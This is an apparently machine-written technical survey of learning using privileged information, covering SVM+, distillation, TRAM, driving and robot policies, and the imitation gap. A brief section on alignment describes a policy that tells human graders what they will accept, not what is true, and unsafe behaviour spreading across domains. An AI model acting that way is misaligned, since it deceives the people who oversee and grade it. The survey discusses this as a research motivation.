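# Privileged Information in Training and Its Effect on How AI Systems Generalize

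## What privileged information is and what it is meant to change

In machine learning, privileged information is information that developers can use to train a model but that the model will not have when it is used. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist formally introduced the idea in 2009. The usual analogy is a teacher who can explain things to a pupil during lessons but will not be there when the pupil meets an algebra problem years later.

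*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a model that has to decide from a biopsy image whether the tissue is cancerous. For old images, the hospital also has a pathologist's written report, which could help in training. During an operation there is no time to consult a pathologist, so the model has to work from the image alone. In another example, a model predicts before surgery how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. The records of past patients include complications during the operation, which can't be known for a new patient before surgery.

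In *Learning to Rank Using Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2013) tried four kinds of privileged information for photographs: lists of attributes (for an animal, "eats fish"), boxes drawn around the object, accompanying text, and annotators' reasons for their labels. When a robot trains in a simulator, its developers may know the simulator's exact state, but the robot's sensors won't provide such exact information in the real world. For a language model, the extra information might be a worked solution or an explanatory instruction.

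Formally, ordinary supervised learning starts from pairs $(x, y)$: an input and the target the model should predict. Here the training set consists of triples

$$(x_1, x_1^*, y_1), \dots, (x_n, x_n^*, y_n),$$

all from one joint distribution $P(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is the privileged information about example $x$. Training has to end in a function $f(x)$, with no place in it for $x^*$. It follows, as Sharmanska and colleagues point out, that $x^*$ can only influence which $f$ the training procedure picks. That is a narrower role than it may sound. A pathologist's report does not give the deployed model any extra facts about the next patient; at best it makes the model a better reader of images.

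### Why the data leave the rule open

Three quantities matter here. The training loss is the average penalty on the examples used for training,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. The in-distribution error $R_P(f)$ is the expected penalty on new examples from the same distribution $P$, which developers estimate by holding some data back. The out-of-distribution (OOD) error $R_Q(f)$ is the expected penalty under some other distribution $Q$. There are as many OOD errors as there are ways for the world to differ from the training set, so the term means little until someone names the shift.

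Training reduces $\hat R$ and a held-out test estimates $R_P$, but neither involves $Q$. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that the ordinary training objective leaves out-of-distribution performance underspecified by definition.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled which background went with which species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

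Consider two rules for naming the species. "Read the bird" goes by plumage and beak. "Read the background" goes by the scene: sky means robin, forest path means cuckoo. If a model could carry out each rule without slips, the error rates would be these:

| Rule | Training photographs | New photographs, same backgrounds | New photographs, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bird | 0% | 0% | 0% |
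| Read the background | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More photographs of the same kind would not help, because every robin against the sky fits both rules equally well. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the term "perfect spurious correlation" for this extreme case, in which some combinations of label and irrelevant attribute never occur in training. A few robins in a forest would make the training loss of the two rules differ slightly. Infinitely many other rules also fit the existing photographs but give different answers on others. For example, a model could use the bird to identify crows and the background for everything else, or use the background whenever the bird is small.

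Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues sort such rules into nested sets in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Some of all possible rules fit the training examples, some of those also work on new data from the same source, and fewer still work when the data change. A shortcut is a feature, like the background, that predicts the target in training but not under the shifts that matter, so rules built on shortcuts pass the test on familiar data but fail under those shifts. The intended rule is the one the developers want. The photographs don't show that the model should use the bird rather than the background, and someone building a landscape classifier would want it to use the background.

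In their own toy example, the task is to tell stars from moons, and shape, number of white pixels and position in the image all predict the answer. A plain fully connected network learned to use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut. The data fit several rules, and the network's design helped determine which one it learned. Researchers call such built-in tendencies inductive biases, which also come from the optimiser and even the random starting weights.

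Chance alone can greatly change how well a network generalizes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Each network then learned a new task, giving the angle between two lines that join cities, from examples whose four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of that kind, the median network was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' losses in the first round of training all lay within a 5% band. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that reached 30% on mixed examples,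 about as many as a random draw would give. The setting was small and artificial, and even the best network got half the mixed examples wrong, but loss would have given a developer almost no help in choosing the networks that generalized better.

A model can also learn a bad rule because that rule is more accurate than the good one on familiar data, and this is harder to correct with privileged information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this case from one in which the good and bad rules are equally accurate on familiar data. In its example of a more accurate bad rule, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a model that ignores the ink loses accuracy on data like the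 data it was trained on. The bird example requires no such loss in principle, since the bird is enough to identify the species.

### Three goals under one name

People supply privileged information in the hope of three different things.

One aim, and the original one, is to learn the same rule from fewer examples. Vapnik and Izmailov state that their goal is "exactly the same" as in ordinary learning, and they want the teacher to make learning faster. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran a simulation in which $x^*$ gave each example's exact distance from the true boundary between two classes. With 200 training examples, a model that learned from a teacher with access to $x^*$ reached an accuracy of 0.95, against 0.87 for a model trained in the ordinary way. With 2,000 examples both reached 0.95, so the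 extra information reduced the data needed but did not change the final accuracy.

Researchers also hope that privileged information will improve accuracy on familiar data, even when examples are plentiful. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Provodin and colleagues tested two leading families of methods on four real datasets, from fields such as e-commerce and healthcare, and found no improvement over models that ignored $x^*$. They also re-examined published gains and found that they could match them by training the ordinary model for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant.

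The remaining goal is to make the model learn a different rule, "read the bird", where training would otherwise have produced "read the background". Only this goal is steering generalization. Both rules can have the same training loss and in-distribution error, so success may not show up in any of the metrics a developer normally checks. A developer can detect it by measuring $R_Q$ for a $Q$ that separates the rules.

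Earlier work judges the usefulness of privileged information almost entirely by savings in computation or sample size, as Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*. Their own measure is more general, but it also compares errors under a single distribution, and our two bird rules are equally good under the distribution of the training photographs. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, raised the possibility that a teacher might bias a model toward robustness against distribution shifts the teacher expects.

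In practice, a method can meet some of the three goals without meeting the others. Koh and colleagues made models predict through human-named properties, and these models matched a standard network on knee x-rays with about a quarter of the data. They made somewhat more errors than the standard network on ordinary bird photographs, but fewer when the backgrounds were shuffled.

To change the rule, $x^*$ has to favour the intended rule in a way that the labels do not. According to *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025), ordinary training cannot do better under a shift of this kind without added prior knowledge or a different objective, and privileged information is one form that such knowledge can take. The outline of the bird favours the intended rule because it separates the pixels that should matter from those that should not. Wing-colour labels do so less clearly. Koh and colleagues gave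 all birds of a species the same attribute labels, and in the training set the background determines the species. The background therefore also determines the wing colour, and a model that reads only backgrounds could in principle predict all 112 attributes correctly. But black wings appear in many species, so the model would have to link them to many different backgrounds. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not rule it out.

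### Why alignment researchers care

Researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended face the same problem with higher stakes. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, a model may do well on its training loss "yet act unsafely in a different setting". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says current alignment training assumes that a model which has learned desirable behaviour in training situations will also show it in the real situations that matter. Sometimes undesirable behaviour carries over instead. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training on medical questions makes a model's answers unsafe, its answers to do-it-yourself questions also become unsafe, at a rate that follows a regular line across models.

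Labels on outputs may not separate good cases from bad. Suppose human graders reward an assistant for correct answers. Wherever the graders know the truth, a policy of saying what is true and a policy of saying what the graders will accept produce the same answers and earn the same rewards. The two policies differ on questions the graders cannot check. A similar problem already occurs on a small scale with abstract puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules models gave as well as their answers. Among the rules that counted as correct, about 30% on text versions of the puzzles and 27% on visual versions were not the rules the puzzles' designers had in mind. A grader who saw only correct outputs would have missed this, which is why supervising something besides the output is appealing.

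### How the information gets in

There are six main routes by which $x^*$ can enter training:

- As input to a teacher: developers train one model that sees $x^*$, then train a student that sees only $x$ to match the teacher's output probabilities, a procedure called distillation.
- As an extra prediction target: the model learns to predict wing colour alongside the species, and the developers ignore the wing-colour output afterwards.
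- As a compulsory intermediate step: the model first predicts wing colour, beak shape and other named concepts, then computes the species from those predictions alone, which makes it a concept bottleneck.
- As a constraint on what the model attends to: training penalises the model when its answer depends on pixels outside the bird's outline.
- As text in the prompt: a language model receives a hint or a worked solution during training, and learns to answer in the same way without it.
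- As an edit to activations or gradients: developers use $x^*$ to alter the model's internal signals, or the updates to its weights, directly.

These routes differ greatly in how much they constrain the final answer. A network trained to predict wing colour as an extra target can get the colour right and still identify the species from the sky in the background, because it may compute the two predictions separately. Koh and colleagues note that changing the predicted concept in such a network does not change the predicted species. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, predicts the species only from the predicted concepts.

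The most impressive result from editing activations came when Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to their networks' internal activations, which raised accuracy on mixed groups of cities from 17% to 90%. Coordinates shuffled among the cities left accuracy at 17%, so the improvement came from the correct geometry rather than from just having an extra signal. But the networks read the geometry off the added signal instead of building their own map. The experiment therefore shows that the right structure is enough for good generalization while it is being supplied, but not that a network would keep that structure once the coordinates were removed.

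## Learning faster from a teacher who sees more

The oldest method designed for privileged information, SVM+, uses $x^*$ to estimate how hard each training example is. Vapnik described it in 2006, and he and Vashist published the first experiments with it in 2009.

### How SVM+ works

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each input a score $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$. The SVM predicts class $y=+1$ when the score is positive and $y=-1$ when it is negative. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes in the training data, the SVM picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. It does this by making $w$ as short as possible while keeping $y_i f(x_i)\ge 1$ for every training example.

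Real data rarely allow this. The SVM therefore gives each example a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it may fall short of 1, and adds the total slack to what it minimises:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for slack. For an example whose correct class is $+1$, a score of 1.2 requires no slack. A score of 0.4 requires a slack of 0.6, because the prediction is right but too close to the boundary. A score of $-0.5$ requires a slack of 1.5, and any slack above 1 means the prediction is wrong.

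Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that having to estimate the slacks makes learning slow. When the classes are separable, an SVM with $N$ input coordinates uses its $n$ examples to estimate $N$ weights. When they are not, it also has to estimate a slack for each example, which makes $N+n$ quantities from the same $n$ examples. If an oracle supplied the slack that each example would have under the best available rule, the SVM would only have to find the boundary, because the slacks would already specify which examples may violate the margin and by how much. Its error bound would shrink in proportion to $1/n$, as it does for separable classes, instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

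No real teacher knows these numbers. SVM+ therefore estimates them from the privileged information, with a second function $\xi(x^*)=\langle w^*,x^*\rangle+b^*$ in place of the $n$ separate slacks:

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\ \tfrac12\big(\|w\|^2+\gamma\|w^*\|^2\big)+C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi(x_i^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi(x_i^*),\quad \xi(x_i^*)\ge 0.$$

Here $\gamma$ limits how complicated the slack function can be. Training fits both functions together, and the deployed model keeps only $f$. In the biopsy example, the slack function might assign large slacks to slides whose reports mention smearing. SVM+ could then allow an error on a smeared slide instead of bending the boundary to classify it correctly. Allowing an error on a single awkward slide with a routine report would be harder, because the same function sets the slack for every slide.

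The two rates differ a lot. The bounds limit excess error, meaning how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule in the set it comes from. Leaving out logarithms and other constants, they compare as follows:

| Training examples | Slow rate, $1/\sqrt n$ | Fast rate, $1/n$ | Slow rate with $h=50$ | Fast rate with $h=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.071 | 0.005 |

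In the simple version, 100 examples at the fast rate give the same error bound as 10,000 at the slow rate. The last two columns account for the VC dimension $h$, which measures how flexible a set of rules is by the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. The bounds then become $\sqrt{h/n}$ for the slow rate and $h/n$ for the fast rate. A linear classifier with 50 features has an $h$ of about 50, so with 100 examples neither bound guarantees anything useful.

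### When the fast rate holds

SVM+ has to learn the slack function from data too, and this can cancel the advantage. Vapnik and Izmailov give a bound for a close relative of SVM+, in which $g(x^*)\ge 0$ marks the examples that $f$ may get wrong. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R_P(f)\ \le\ P\big(g(x^*)\ge 0\big)+O^*\!\left(\frac{h+h^*-\ln\eta}{n}\right),$$

where $h^*$ is the VC dimension of the set of slack functions and $O^*$ hides logarithms. The last term shrinks quickly. But the bound as a whole improves only as fast as the learned $g$ approaches the best slack function, and in standard situations that happens at the slow rate, $\sqrt{h^*/n}$. The bound improves faster only if the teacher has chosen the privileged information, and a set of functions on it, so that hard examples are unusually easy to recognise. Vapnik and Izmailov's "guess" is that a really intelligent teacher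 can do this.

*On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) extended the idea beyond SVMs. Its method, Privileged ERM, is a version of empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule with the lowest training loss. The speed-up again depends on properties of the privileged information.

Later work narrowed those conditions. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, studied a simple case in which a function of $x^*$ decides which training examples to ignore. Ignoring an example costs as much as getting it wrong, so the combined loss is

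$$\max\big\{\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y],\ \mathbf 1[\phi(x^*)=1]\big\},$$

where $\phi(x^*)=1$ means "ignore". Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimensions of the two sets of functions simply add up. Sharoni and Sabato constructed a counterexample: two sets of dimension $d$ whose combination has dimension $3d$. They also showed that the error guarantee for Privileged ERM can match or beat the ordinary one only if $h^*$ is at most about $2.25h$.

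Richer privileged information is therefore not necessarily better. For example, if the deployed model sees low-resolution images and the teacher sees high-resolution ones, the set of functions on the teacher's images may well be too large for any guarantee. The result covers only worst-case guarantees for one method and one kind of loss, so privileged information could still help in practice. Sharoni and Sabato suggest it might make optimisation easier, for instance by identifying outliers.

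SVM+ can also make only limited use of $x^*$, however good it is. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that an ordinary SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution. A pathologist's report therefore affects the final classifier only through one number per slide, the slide's weight in training.

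The reverse is not true. In the counterexample, three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, have classes $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. With weights of 4, 6 and 2, a weighted SVM learns $f(x)=3-2x$, which gets the first two points right and the third wrong. No choice of privileged information makes SVM+ find this rule, because the weighted average loss in any SVM+ solution must be at least as high as the plain average. On balance, the harder examples cannot carry less weight than the easier ones. Here the weighted average is 2/3 and the plain average is 4/3.

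### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues replaced the slack function with a teacher whose predictions the student copies. Their method, generalized distillation, works with any kind of model and has three steps:

1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^*$.
2. Compute the teacher's soft label for each training example, $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns a list of scores into probabilities.
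3. Train a student $f_s$, which sees only $x$, by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big],\qquad \ell(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k .$$

The imitation weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the student learns only from the true labels, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher. The temperature $T$ controls how soft the teacher's labels are. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 4 for robin, 2 for thrush and 0 for crow. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At $T=4$ they are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the teacher's ranking of thrush above crow affects the student's loss much more.

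A developer could instead train a model to predict $x^*$ from $x$ and then use the prediction as an extra input. Lopez-Paz and colleagues advise against this in the biopsy example, because predicting the pathologist's report is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous.

Their argument for faster learning starts from an assumption. If the student approaches the teacher at a rate of $1/n^\alpha$, and the teacher approaches the truth at the fast rate, then the student's excess error is at most

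$$O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|+|\mathcal F_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_l+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $|\mathcal F_s|$ and $|\mathcal F_t|$ measure the flexibility of student and teacher, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error of the best possible teacher, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the error the best possible student makes in copying the teacher. This improves on ordinary learning if the teacher is simple and accurate and $\alpha$ is above ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to be above ½ because a soft label carries more information than a hard one, but they do not prove it.

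Their simulations show that the kind of privileged information matters a great deal. Each used 200 training examples with 50 features:

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Ordinary model | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The features without the noise that the student sees | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
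| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The student improved when $x^*$ conveyed something about the rule that applied to every example. Clean features didn't help, because the noise in the student's input was random and no teacher could show the student how to remove it. The last row simulates drawing a box around the object in a photograph. This didn't help the student either, even though the teacher had exact information about which part of the input mattered.

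### What remains after longer training

Even the successes in this table depend on data being scarce. Provodin and colleagues found that the student's lead disappeared by 2,000 examples in the distance simulation and by about 5,000 in the simulation with three fixed features.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also reported gains on real data. In one experiment, the teacher received MNIST handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and the student received them at 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation clearly beat ordinary training. Provodin and colleagues found that the original experiment had stopped after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. When they trained all the models for longer, the gain vanished. Distillation didn't save computation either, since the teacher first needed 50 epochs of its own.

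Another experiment, on predicting the forces in the joints of a robot arm, contained a mistake. The code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so higher temperatures pushed the student's targets toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero, the student did as well as it ever had.

One of the original gains, however, came mainly from giving the student more labelled data. Distillation did not help with 300 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It helped when the teacher also labelled the rest of the 50,000-image training set, for which the student had no labels. A developer with many unlabelled examples that include $x^*$ can benefit from a teacher in the same way.

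### TRAM and label noise

Privileged information might also help a model learn despite wrong labels. If $x^*$ records who labelled each example, a network could learn to attribute some labels to a careless annotator and not to features of the input. In 2022, Collier and colleagues designed TRAM (transfer and marginalize) to do this. TRAM has two output heads on top of shared layers that process $x$. Developers first train the shared layers together with a head that also receives $x^*$. They then freeze the shared layers and train the other head, which does not receive $x^*$ and is the only one they deploy. The privileged head is meant to "explain away" the wrong labels, so that the shared layers learn features less distorted by them.

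Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that privileged information helps most when it makes clean and noisy labels easy to tell apart and lets the network easily memorise the noisy ones. When the privileged information predicted the label too well, methods that used it often did worse than ordinary training.

Provodin and colleagues re-examined TRAM on the synthetic task from the original work. The correct answer is $\sin(2\pi x)$, but a bad annotator replaces 30% of the labels with random numbers between $-1$ and 1. After enough training, both TRAM and an ordinary network learned the average label for each $x$. Because the random labels average zero, this was $0.7\sin(2\pi x)$ rather than the correct curve. Collier and colleagues had described their success as a close fit to this average. TRAM reached it in fewer epochs than the ordinary network, but it did so just as quickly when Provodin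 and colleagues gave the privileged head a row of zeros instead of $x^*$, so the speed came from the design of the network.

The control with zeros is convincing on this task, but it doesn't show what happens with real annotators, whose mistakes may follow patterns that a network could learn.

### Four larger datasets

Provodin and colleagues then tried both methods on real data. In the Repeat Buyers dataset, for example, $x$ describes a shopper and a product, $y$ is whether the shopper buys it, and $x^*$ includes whether the shopper first clicked on it.

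| Dataset | Teacher, with $x^*$ | Ordinary model | Distilled student | TRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers | 73.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Heart Disease | 67.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Smoker or Drinker | 73.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |

The first two rows measure how well a model ranks cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other two give accuracy in percent. The teacher scored highest in every row, so the privileged information helped a model that had it, but none of that advantage passed to the students.

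Probability theory helps explain why. Suppose a perfect teacher sees both $x$ and $x^*$ and gives the true probability of each answer. For a given shopper and product, the student cannot tell whether a click will follow, so the best it can do is to average the teacher's answers over both possibilities:

$$\mathbb E\big[\,p(y\mid x,x^*)\ \big|\ x\,\big]=p(y\mid x).$$

An ordinary model also learns this from the labels, given enough of them. The teacher can help the student learn it from less data, but it can't change what the student eventually learns.

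The case for privileged information is therefore strongest when data are scarce, and the large datasets do not test that case. Provodin and colleagues give sizes for some of them, all between 90,000 and 900,000 examples. A hospital with 200 biopsies is closer to the simulations in which distillation worked, but the teacher in those simulations had nearly perfect information about the boundary, which a hospital is unlikely to have. Provodin and colleagues accept that privileged information can help in small, stylised examples, but say nobody has yet confirmed this in realistic settings.

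### Tabular foundation models

*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026) reports a more recent positive result. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it can predict the labels of other rows without further training. Because a program generates the synthetic tables, developers know exactly what produced each one, but they normally discard that information. Ding and Akoglu used this knowledge as privileged information when training a model to detect outliers.

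The most striking loss curves come from models that still had the extra information during testing. One small model received the true mean and variance behind every data point. It needed 250 epochs to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1,500, but it also received these values during testing. Another model used summary statistics that anyone can compute from a new table, so they were not privileged information.

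The main model meets the definition. It includes a small network that learns to reconstruct an encoded description of the generating program from the table itself. Training starts with the true description and gradually replaces it with the reconstruction, which is all the model has at test time. On new tables from the same kinds of generator, the model did significantly better after 900 epochs than a baseline did after 1,500. When Ding and Akoglu encoded the descriptions with off-the-shelf language models instead of their own encoder, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the gain did not come simply from extra inputs, which had been the problem with TRAM.

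On 57 real-world datasets, the evidence supports faster learning but not a better final model. The privileged model after 650 epochs did not differ significantly from the baseline after 920 ($p=0.30$), and the same was true after 700 and 1,050 epochs, respectively ($p=0.12$). The privileged model used roughly a third less training, not counting about a day on one graphics processor to train the encoder. Because it always had fewer epochs in these comparisons, they cannot show whether it would have performed better with equal training.

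Ding and Akoglu also prove that knowing the generator lowers the best achievable error, but the predictors in their theorem take the privileged information as an input. A deployed model receives only the table. Privileged training may bring a limited network closer to the best possible prediction from the table alone, but by definition it can't improve on that prediction.

### The bounds assume that nothing shifts

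The bounds for SVM+, Privileged ERM and generalized distillation all assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution $P$. They limit only $R_P$, the error under $P$, and not the error under any shifted distribution $Q$.

Such a bound cannot distinguish a model that uses the bird from one that uses the background when the backgrounds match the species perfectly. A model that uses only backgrounds would satisfy even a guarantee that $R_P$ is below 1% after 100 photographs instead of 10,000.

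SVM+ helps particularly little here. If a rule in its set classifies every photograph correctly with enough margin, the best slacks are all zero, so $x^*$ adds no information about them and an ordinary SVM already learns at the fast rate. Changing the weights on the photographs doesn't help either, because a rule that makes no errors has zero loss under any weights. The weights could matter if a few photographs showed robins in a forest, since a rule that relies on the background would get those wrong.

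Distillation could favour the right rule for a reason that the bounds leave out. Suppose the teacher sees only the pixels inside the bird's outline. It might be 99% sure of a bright adult robin but only 70% sure of a dull young one, with the same sky behind both. A student can match both answers by reading the plumage, but not by reading only the background, which would give both photographs the same answer. The soft labels therefore distinguish two rules that the species names do not. This advantage disappears if the teacher is equally sure of every robin. The student must also be able to work out from the photograph what the teacher saw. In the simulation where the relevant features changed from one example to the next, the student could not tell which ones they were, and it learned almost nothing from a teacher that was right 96% of the time.

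## Choosing information the model can recover and that stays reliable

Before training on privileged information $x^*$, developers can check whether the student can recover what it needs of $x^*$ from its own input. They can also check whether the relation between $x^*$ and the target will hold under the distribution shifts that matter.

The shopping and asteroid models could not recover $x^*$, but learning from the teacher did them almost no harm, because averaging a teacher's answers gives a correct prediction. Averaging decisions is riskier, which is why much of the research on recoverability concerns students that act, such as cars and robots.

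### Driving from a map, then from a camera

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a car to drive in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The simulator gives the teacher an exact overhead map of the road, lane boundaries, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians ahead. The teacher learns to predict the next few points the car should head for, using about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student receives an image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and learns to predict the same points as the teacher. Because the teacher has the map, it can learn how to drive without also learning to interpret camera images, which is then the main thing the student has to learn.

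The student can recover most of what the teacher uses. Lanes, red lights and cars ahead appear in the camera image as well as on the map, but a pedestrian behind a van appears only on the map.

Chen and colleagues tested several ways of training the student, in a town and weather that were new to it:

| How the camera model learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| From the autopilot directly | 20% |
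| From the teacher, on the autopilot's drives | 16% |
| From the teacher, also in situations the student got itself into | 64% |
| From the teacher, for every possible command at once | 96% |
| From the teacher, with both additions | 100% |

Copying a teacher with a map was no better than copying the autopilot. The improvement came from querying the teacher more. The autopilot's recorded drives show only what it did on near-perfect routes, but the teacher can give waypoints for all four commands at any moment, including when the student has drifted off course. Training on situations the student itself gets into is called on-policy training. The 20% completion rate for direct copying is also unusually low, partly because the recorded drives contained no deliberate errors to recover from. An earlier system that copied an expert directly, but added such errors, completed 92% of the same routes.

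Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the map itself, but reconstructing everything the teacher saw was harder than copying its decisions. One network predicted the map from the camera image, and another used the prediction to drive. The predicted maps looked good on training and validation images but were wrong for slightly unfamiliar views, which made the driving network fail. This version completed 32% of routes in the new town and weather, or 62% after training on drives with added errors.

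The student can also fail to recover the information when conditions differ from those in training. On empty roads in the new town, in a later version of CARLA with different graphics, the student completed every route in familiar weather but only 70% in unfamiliar weather. The teacher completed every route in both, because the map looks the same in any weather.

### Recovering hidden conditions from movement

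Slippery ground changes how a robot's legs move, although the robot's joint sensors do not measure slipperiness itself. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this effect to train a four-legged robot. They trained a policy, or rule for choosing actions, in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The policy had access to 17 privileged numbers $e$: the weight and position of the robot's load, the strength of each of 12 motors, and the friction and height of the terrain. An encoder $\mu$ compressed these to eight numbers, $z=\mu(e)$, and the policy chose leg movements based on the robot's current state, its previous action and $z$.

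The real robot has no access to $e$. Another network, $\phi$, therefore estimates $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

Training minimises $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$, using the true $z_t$ from the simulator. Kumar and colleagues gathered the training data while the simulated robot walked using $\phi$'s estimates, which were random at first. If the robot had used the true values, the data would have contained only smooth walking, and $\phi$ would not have been trained on the stumbles that its own errors cause.

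They then tested the robot in simulation under slightly more extreme conditions than in training, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6:

| What the robot had to go on | Success |
|---|---|
| The true $z$, available only in simulation | 76.2% |
| $\hat z$, estimated from recent movement (RMA) | 73.5% |
| No information, with one cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
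| The RMA policy with its estimates switched off | 52.1% |

RMA lost less than three points by having to estimate $z$, while estimating the original numbers worked much worse. Different conditions can affect movement in the same way, so the robot can't always tell them apart, but in those cases it usually doesn't need to. The student only has to recover the part of $x^*$ that changes what it should do.

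The real robot coped with conditions that were not in the simulator. It walked across a foam mattress and, with plastic on its feet, crossed an oily sheet in 90% of attempts. On the oil, parts of $\hat z$ changed when the robot began to slip. It got down a flight of stairs in 70% of attempts. Half a second of leg movements contains no information about a step the robot has not reached, and Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the failures to its lack of vision.

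### The imitation gap

Suppose one of two closed doors is safe. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 1, and opening the other incurs a penalty of 10. Either the teacher or the student can first look through a window to see which door is safe, for a penalty of 0.1. The teacher already has this information, so it opens the safe door straight away. The student doesn't have it, and each door is equally likely to be safe.

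| | Opens left | Opens right | Looks first | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, when left is safe | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Teacher, when right is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Student that copies the teacher | 50% | 50% | 0% | −4.5 |
| Best possible student | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

The copying student never looks, because the teacher never does, so it earns $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-10)=-4.5$ on average. The best student looks, which reduces its reward by 0.1, and then opens the safe door. It earns $1-0.1=0.9$, which is 5.4 more than the copying student.

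More demonstrations only bring the student closer to an even split. On-policy training, which helped so much with driving, doesn't help here either, because whenever the student asks what to do at the doors, the teacher tells it to open one. A green light above the safe door would solve the problem, because the student could then recover what the teacher knows and earn 1 by copying.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy of the student that copies it. They also proved a general rule for what such a student learns. Let $s$ be the full situation and $o$ the part of it the student observes. A student that copies as well as possible ends up with

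$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb E\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big],$$

the teacher's action probabilities averaged over every situation that looks the same to the student. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) likewise warns that copying can fail when an expert's choices differ significantly between underlying states.

A teacher with only slightly more information than its student can still harm the student's learning. Weihs and colleagues trained students that could see only a few squares around them to find a goal in a grid. Students did almost as well as possible when their teacher could see equally far, but much worse when it could see even a little further. The largest differences in sight were not always the most harmful, so the size of the teacher's information advantage is only a rough guide to the harm.

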